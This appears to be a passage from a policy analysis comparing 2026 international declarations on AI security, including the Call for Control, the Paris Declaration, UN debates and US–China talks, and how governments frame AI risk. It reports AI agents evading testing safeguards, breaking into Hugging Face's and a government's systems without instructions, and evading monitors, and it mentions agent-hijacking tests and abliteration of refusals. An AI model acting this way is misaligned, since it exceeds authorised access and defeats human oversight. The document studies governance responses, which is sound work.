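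NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* makes four requests of the leaders of organisations: to assess risk and decide who is accountable, to put basic security first, to give security chiefs authority and money, and to stay involved as the threats change. It covers AI both as a tool for attackers and as a means of defence. The five governments made no commitments of their own. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) found that the statement gave few details and mostly repeated standard advice, such as prompt patching.

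Access to the best defensive tools caused tension even among these allies. New Zealand's agency said it was using frontier models to understand the risks. Reuters reported that Anthropic had disabled a version of Mythos earlier that month after the US government ordered the company to suspend some foreign access.

The break-in at Hugging Face changed what heads of government were willing to put in writing. Norway and Finland led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on September 21, 2026. It states that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". The declaration thus describes AI as a source of security breaches that have already happened, whereas at Bletchley this was described as a possibility.

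The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

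Asking companies for mandatory testing is odd, because only a government can make a test mandatory. The leaders who signed could propose laws requiring tests in their own countries, but the text does not commit them to do so. The proposed institution matters more for checking compliance, because no earlier declaration in this series proposed an outside body to do this.

Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the European Commission signed on the first day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline, and France hosted its own declaration seven weeks later.

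### The UN track

The UN has worked on state behaviour in cyberspace for much longer than on AI. In July 2025 its members adopted by consensus the final report of a working group on the subject. The report reaffirms 11 voluntary norms from 2015, under which states should protect supply chains and should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. The report mentions AI mainly as one of several new technologies that could give attackers new openings.

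These norms fit AI-enabled attacks by a state fairly well, since a hospital's systems are off limits whether a soldier or an AI agent attacks them. They are a poor fit for control incidents, such as a private company's agent breaking into a foreign server without instructions. No state has attacked anyone in that case. The norm on territory covers only what a state knowingly allows, and the company's government probably doesn't know about the break-in.

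A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, succeeded the working group in 2026. It also decides by consensus, so any of its 193 members can block a new norm on AI agents. The UN's directory of national contact points for cyber incidents, which more than 100 states have joined, may be more useful in the short run. A government could use it to warn another about a runaway agent without waiting for states to agree on a definition.

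The Security Council took up AI on September 23, 2026. *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that the heads of three of the largest AI companies briefed the Council and warned that AI systems could soon improve themselves, escape human control and threaten international security. Le Grand Continent's *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes the events as unprecedented. Unlike the bodies behind the other texts, the Council can impose binding obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

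### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have discussed AI more than they have made written commitments about it. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. In China's account of that meeting, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

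The more specific terms come from American officials. Trump said the leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Until a written statement confirms it, it's safer to treat this as Bessent's description than as a commitment by China.

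A written requirement for human involvement would still be a loose standard for cyberattacks. In the agent-run campaigns of 2026, people mostly chose the targets and the agents did the rest, so attacks on hundreds of organisations technically involved a human. A useful rule would specify which decisions a person has to make, such as whether to enter a particular network.

The incident channel could matter more, because one government could easily mistake a control incident in the other country for an attack, and a channel lets the operator's government explain quickly. But a state behind a deliberate attack would also have every reason to call it an accident. The explanation would be far more credible if it came with the agent's instructions and logs. Companies hold these records and may not want to give them to a rival power.

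### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

President Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 participants on November 9, 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The resulting declaration lists the earlier efforts it builds on, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul company commitments, the Call for Control and the AI meeting at the G7's Evian summit in June 2026.

The published lists of signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated November 10, lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, but adds a tenth company, the Japanese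 developer Sakana AI, and four civil society signatories. The declaration is still open for endorsement.

The versions also differ in wording. In the Dutch version and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree that results are urgent in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version, which may be an earlier draft, omits verification. The omission would be significant if it were deliberate, because verification implies checking by someone other than the company.

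*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent took part but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Most of the countries behind the September call, including Germany, Spain and Singapore, have not signed yet either. The UK hopes to assemble a wider group in 2027, when it chairs the G20, which includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced on November 30 that it would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI.

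Three parts of the Paris text go beyond most earlier declarations. The first is *common evaluation*. Governments, researchers and developers commit to a shared framework for testing frontier models, especially for misuse in cyber and weapons fields and for loss of control. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols and test results. An international network of government institutes that test AI could help make the results comparable.

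A standard format won't be enough to make the repository's results comparable. In the US AI Safety Institute's hijacking tests, the success rate against the same agent rose from 11% to 81% when the testers wrote better attacks. If one country published the first figure for its favourite model and another published the second for a competitor's, the repository would show a large difference that didn't exist. The participants would also have to agree on the attacks, the number of attempts and the tools a model gets. The most informative results about hacking ability are often sensitive, so the public part of the repository may include few of them.

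The second new element is a commitment by developers to *shutdown mechanisms*, which are reliable ways to halt any model operations "within their control", including those of models still in training or used only inside the company. Covering internal use is an improvement, because OpenAI was still testing the models that entered Hugging Face's systems. A developer can stop such a model by ending its processes, cancelling its passwords and cutting its network access. The model can then issue no further commands, but any program it has left on another company's server may keep running.

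The words "within their control" in the Paris Declaration exclude stolen copies and open-weight models that others have downloaded. The signatories acknowledge the related risk of *abliteration*, in which someone removes an open-weight model's refusals by finding and deleting the internal pattern behind them, but they promise no particular measure against it. The declaration includes a mechanism for shutting a model down but doesn't specify when a developer has to use it. The Seoul commitments have a rule about when to stop, though no mechanism for doing so, so a company that signed both has committed to a rule and a mechanism, at least in outline.

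The third is *sharing information about incidents*. Signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and warning signs of serious harm. The Paris text does not define a control incident, though the US agencies had published their definition about a month earlier (roughly, an agent breaking its limits without instructions). Governments now treat such events as a category to report, which is welcome. However, "recognize the value" is weak wording, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether they need a cooperation mechanism. They set no deadline or severity threshold for reports and did not specify where to send them.

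The text describes information sharing between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies, but it does not mention sharing with victims. Hugging Face might hear about the next incident that affects it because it is an AI company and a signatory. A hospital would depend on its government for that information.

The signatories also promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the main authority is the US government, which didn't sign and relies largely on the voluntary White House Accord. This standard is lenient, so the companies can easily comply with it. The declaration includes confidential channels for whistleblowers, and policy makers recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage across borders.

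### The texts compared

| Text | Roles of AI named | What signatories undertake | Who signed, and who didn't | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Tool, source | Shared research; each country's own policies | 28 countries and the EU at first, including the US and China | No procedure |
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | All three | Voluntary actions for developers, including testing and protection of weights | G7 leaders welcomed it; organisations can adopt it | Developers' answers to the OECD questionnaire |
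| Seoul government texts (2024) | Source | Cooperation; work with companies on safeguards | Ten countries and the EU; more joined the ministers' statement, but not China | Whether shared thresholds appeared |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Target; other severe risks in general | Safety frameworks; no development or deployment above intolerable risk | 16 companies at first | Read the published frameworks |
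| Paris summit statement (2025) | None specifically | Open, inclusive and ethical AI | About 60 countries, including China; not the US or UK | No procedure |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | None specifically | Voluntary cooperation under seven headings | Broad support, including the US, China and UK | Whether the shared tools appear |
| Five Eyes call (June 2026) | Tool | Nothing; advises organisations | Cyber agencies of five countries | No procedure |
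| Call for Control (September 2026) | Source | Little; asks companies, governments and the UN to act | 20 countries and the European Commission at first; not the US, China, UK or France | Proposes an institution that could enable verification |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Tool, source; target in part | Common evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident sharing | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch list; not the US, China, Google or Meta | Independent evaluation; published results |
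| UN cyberspace report (2025) | Mainly tool | Voluntary norms for states | All UN members, by consensus | Other states' accusations |
| US and China (autumn 2026) | Source, in general | Announced: a dialogue and an incident channel. Reported only: guardrails, humans in military decisions | Two presidents | Whether the channel works |

International declarations cover attacks on AI systems the least, even though standards bodies have written about them at length. Governments may see these attacks as a technical problem for companies. But theft of a frontier model's weights is also an international matter, because a thief can disregard every other commitment made about that model.

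### Promises kept and broken

CeSIA argues that the Paris Declaration is too weak. According to Stanciuc's report, it contains no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair, especially because risk thresholds were due at the French summit of February 2025, and France's second AI declaration, 21 months later, still has none. It also has no penalties, and no body that could find a signatory in breach.

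The best defence of the declaration is that common evaluation is a sensible first step, because countries cannot agree on a limit until they can measure what they want to limit. If evaluators get different results for the same model, a shared threshold would only start arguments about whose test counts. But this defence gets weaker with each summit, because governments have been promising to work on evaluation since Bletchley.

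Developers' record on earlier promises is mixed. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, later obtained access to important models. Its April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview are among the best public evidence on AI models' hacking ability. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published safety policies, while 20 had signed the Seoul commitments by then.

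Promises not to train or deploy models without sufficient safeguards have a worse record. In *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, CeSIA accused Anthropic in early 2026 of breaking its flagship commitment never to train or deploy a model before showing that its safeguards were sufficient. The commitment was the company's own policy, but it closely resembles the last of the Seoul promises. A company can revise such a policy whenever competition makes it expensive to keep.

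International commitments have not reliably restrained states in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly endorsed a norm against attacking critical infrastructure on December 23, 2015. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to some 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Earlier that year, the US and Chinese presidents had agreed that neither country would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye then reported a sharp fall in break-ins by groups based in China, but it had begun about a year before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement.

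Governments have been much better at keeping promises to build something. According to a statement published by the UK Parliament, the Bletchley summit led to a "State of the Science" report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK launched its institute in the run-up to the same summit, and the OECD's questionnaire followed the G7's promise. These projects cost governments little and gave officials something to show at the next meeting. If the pattern holds, the Paris repository will probably appear, while developers may be slower to report their own control incidents. The sample is small, though, and other examples might suggest a different pattern.

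Non-binding texts can also turn into binding ones. The 2023 joint guidelines led to a European Standard. In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to have them. The Seoul promises don't fully explain the law, since legislators had other reasons, but a requirement is easier to pass when several of the companies it covers have already accepted it in public.

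SB 53 could also help enforce the Paris promises. If OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the shutdown commitment into their frameworks and described when they would use it, California could fine them for breaking it.

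## How governments frame the risk

Officials can accurately describe the same break-in in different ways. When OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, a product regulator could have seen a defective product. A defence official could have seen proof that such models work as weapons, while someone worried about foreign rivals might have thought first about how valuable the models would be to steal. A health official in a poor country might have wondered who would help if the ministry's own systems were broken into.

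A *frame* is a choice about what is threatened, by whom, and who should act. The political scientist Robert Entman described framing in roughly these terms in 1993, as singling out a problem, a cause and a remedy. Five frames are common in official documents on AI security.

| Frame | Most prominent in | What is threatened | By whom or what | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective product | EU | People's health, safety and rights | Badly made systems | Providers, before they sell |
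| National contest | US | The country's technological lead | Foreign rivals, and rules that slow companies down | Companies, with government help |
| Security threat | UK | The public and essential services | Criminals, hostile states and, increasingly, the models | Government testers and developers |
| State control | China | Social order as well as computer systems | Harmful content, foreign interference, runaway technology | The state, through companies |
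| Unequal access | India and many developing countries | Countries without their own models or experts | Concentration of AI in a few countries | Governments and companies that have the technology |

### The frames in the governments' own words

EU lawmakers wrote in Article 1 of the AI Act that its purpose is to improve "the functioning of the internal market" and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The Act treats cybersecurity as one quality of a well-made product, and high-risk systems need a CE mark, as toys and lifts do. This approach works well for recruitment software but less well for an agent that causes harm before it reaches the market, because the Act largely excludes research and testing at that stage.

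US executive orders since 2025 mainly treat AI as an international competition to win. President Trump's January 2025 order set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued that December, describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy". This framing can make domestic safety rules look like a threat, and the December order largely targeted state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome.

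British ministers talk more about danger. In July 2026, Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper called AI the greatest security challenge of the next decade and urged countries to cooperate before the technology fell into the wrong hands, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). Ten days later, Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. The models responsible had been in their own developer's hands, so a warning about the "wrong hands" doesn't cover this case.

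China's rules for public generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values", so regulators treat a chatbot's political answers and its leaked training data as parts of the same problem. A Western security team would normally consider the political answers outside its responsibilities.

India's November 2025 AI governance guidelines include the principle "Innovation over Restraint", and its government subsidises computing power for local developers. Many developing countries worry mainly about being excluded from access to AI. The United States gave them a concrete reason to worry in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend some foreign access to Mythos. A foreign bank without access can run the same flawed software as an American bank but learn about the flaw months later.

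These labels describe emphasis, and every government mixes frames. For example, the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, finds in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, treats AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". The order (Federal Register, 2026) presents cybersecurity as a way to increase "our global AI dominance". Its policy is to harden systems against "external threats" and protect American intellectual property from theft. That covers AI as a tool and a target, but an American company's own misbehaving agent is hard to describe as an external threat.

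Governments also frame the risk differently for different audiences. At a UN Security Council meeting in December 2024, the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, warned that AI could make cyberattacks "more destructive, harder to trace", according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*. The British ambassador at the same meeting, Kariuki, chose a much more optimistic title, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, than a British minister would probably choose now.

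### What changed when the institutes changed their names

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. Otherwise the institute's work changed little. It had tested models for hacking and weapons risks from the start, and it continued to study loss of control. A few months after the renaming, it helped launch a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, which most people would call safety research.

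The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The second renaming barely changed its duties. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows American science policy, listed the centre's tasks in 2025, and the corresponding entries on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly identical, with "SI" in place of "AI".

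The 2025 renaming mattered more. The centre now assesses "adversary" systems for backdoors and "malign foreign influence". It also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and is supposed to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

The US AI Safety Institute's hijacking tests changed focus after it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2025 it tested an agent running on an American model to learn how to write better tests. In September 2025, under its new name, it compared American and Chinese models and reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on American models to follow malicious instructions. It has since assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Buyers can use such comparisons, and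 the DeepSeek result may well be right. But the center has a duty to promote American dominance and therefore a stake in the outcome, so outsiders have reason to check the method before relying on the ranking.

Much of the older safety work has survived. The original institute had written draft guidance on misuse, and NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on the centre's draft about measuring *uplift*, which is how much AI adds to a person's ability to do something, such as carry out a cyberattack.

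Under its list of duties, the centre is meant to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and loss of control isn't on the list. It still helped to write the October 2026 guide on control incidents, most likely because agents that break their limits had become a demonstrable risk by then.

### From "safe, secure and trustworthy" to "super"

The titles of U.S. presidential orders on AI show how the emphasis has changed. President Biden's order, reprinted in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), put safety first. Trump's January 2025 order had "Removing Barriers to American Leadership" in its title. The title of the June 2026 order included "Security" again, next to "Innovation". The September 29 order on terminology is titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*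 (White House, 2026).

Agencies adopted the new term quickly. By the afternoon of September 30, NIST had retitled its main AI page, although the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". The State Department extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles but kept the old term in legal language and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), making it due on November 28.

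So far the order has had little effect on technical work. NIST describes the vocabulary of its new "SI" attack taxonomy as consistent with the research literature, and terms such as "poisoning" are unchanged. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the law firm Wiley Rein expects more difficulty with compliance, because federal terms may diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' own policies. A supplier could then face an "SI" clause in a federal contract and an "AI" clause in a state one, and would need legal advice on whether they cover the same software.

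The term "superintelligence" frames the technology favorably. Giella reports that Trump said on December 4, "It's not artificial, it's super," though he added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful. The word used to refer to what many researchers fear most, and in the same week's news Meta's chief AI officer used it in that older sense, warning that superintelligence was coming soon. An American official who wants to give the same warning now has to use a different word.

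### The turn towards human control

The idea that people should stay in control of AI predates 2026, especially in China. At the Security Council's 2023 debate, China warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse" (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). That October, China's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to always remain under human control. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 repeated this position in nearly identical words, though its appearance in an account of a meeting with an American president was new.

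In 2026 many more governments discussed the subject, and they could cite actual events. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Secretary-General named runaway AI as one of three existential threats. On September 23, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

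The Security Council met on the same day, and the Center on International Cooperation calls it the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Council this was a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

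The governments' answers differed widely on what "human control" should involve. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency, summarises several speeches. France wanted AI development to keep pace with people's ability to understand and control the risks, and asked for a global governance mechanism. The UK's foreign secretary said the benefits depended on having regulation in place. China's ambassador called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. Russia's representative also put human control first, but insisted that each state should decide on its own controls.

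The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But the United States had just agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents, so it evidently objected more to global institutions than to talking about control.

"Human control" can mean that an operator can stop an agent, that a government can direct the companies in its territory, or that a person makes each military decision. Each can exist without the others. For example, a state with complete power over its AI companies may still have agents that evade their monitors. Security standards can help operators stop agents, but they can't help resolve the disagreement among delegates in New York over whether Russia or the UN should set the rules.

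### Do frames shape the rules?

If the way governments frame the cybersecurity risks of AI shapes their rules, anyone who wants different rules should start by changing how officials talk about those risks. To support the claim that framing shapes rules, one must show that governments frame the risks differently, that the duties they impose differ in matching ways, and that nothing simpler explains the match.

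Governments frame the risk differently, and their framing matches the duties they impose fairly well. The EU regulates AI much as it regulates other products. China approves public chatbots partly based on their answers to political questions, the US government relies on agreements with companies, and the UK tests models without a general AI law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford found a similar pattern across digital policy in *Digital Empires* (2023), which contrasts a market-driven American model with a state-driven Chinese one and a rights-driven European one. However, the book covers far more than security and predates most of the rules on frontier models.

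The premise about simpler causes is much weaker. Under the EU's treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, while the EU has broad powers over its internal market, so EU lawmakers would probably have had to write something like a product law even if they had all thought of AI as a weapon. In China, the state controlled online content long before chatbots, and regulators extended their existing system. An American president can instruct agencies and bargain with companies, but needs Congress to create most new legal duties. In all three cases, the available legal powers may have shaped both the rules and how officials describe the problem.

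The presence of leading AI companies does not fully explain how a government regulates AI. The United States and China both have such companies, but only China requires a security assessment before a chatbot that could influence public opinion is released to the public. California, home to most of the leading American developers, has imposed binding duties on them, while the federal government preferred a voluntary accord.

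The United States is close to the best test of whether a government's framing of AI risk affects its rules, because the framing changed while the legal system and companies stayed largely the same. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their training runs, their safety test results and how they protected their model weights. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and announced a policy of AI dominance three days later, so the framing and the reporting requirement changed together. This is probably the strongest evidence that a sceptic would accept that framing affects rules, though the sceptic would add that a president who dislikes regulation would choose both the lighter rules and the language that justifies them.

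The same case also provides evidence against the claim. The administration was still using the language of dominance in June 2026, but it had begun to place more duties on AI developers, or at least make more requests of them. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the June order sought 30 days of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The White House Accord followed in September, with the framing much the same. More capable models and the summer's break-ins are the obvious explanation for the added requests. The emphasis on dominance may have helped shorten the access period, but it didn't prevent early testing.

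The British case is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Developers gained no new legal duties when the institute was renamed, and they gave it access to their models voluntarily both before and after the change.

Technical requirements are also becoming more alike, even where governments frame the risk differently. The EU's Code of Practice, California's law and the G7's code of conduct all cover the protection of model weights and call for developers to assess dangerous capabilities. The Paris Declaration also uses the American agencies' term "control incidents". This makes sense because planted instructions hijack AI agents in the same way in every country, the same experts sit on several standards committees, and companies that sell worldwide prefer to run a single security programme.

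Agreement among governments can be superficial. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019 and found that they converged on a few principles, such as transparency, but differed considerably on what the principles meant and how to apply them. Security measures are more concrete than ethical principles, so agreement on them is probably more substantial. But two countries can both require incident reports and still disagree on whether a company has one hour or 15 days to file them, and on whether anyone outside the government will read them.

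On this evidence, frames have little influence on which safeguards engineers use. They seem to have more influence on what else the rules cover, such as political content in China or foreign models in the United States, and on whether safeguards are compulsory. Even there, a frame's influence is hard to separate from that of the political preferences behind it.

Researchers could test this better by recording what each country requires against a threat with no obvious political content, such as indirect prompt injection, before and after a change of frame with a known date. They could then do the same for a politically sensitive subject, such as what chatbots may say about elections. If frames mainly affect rules on politically sensitive subjects, the requirements on prompt injection should keep converging however ministers describe the problem, while the rules on election answers should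 change with the frame.
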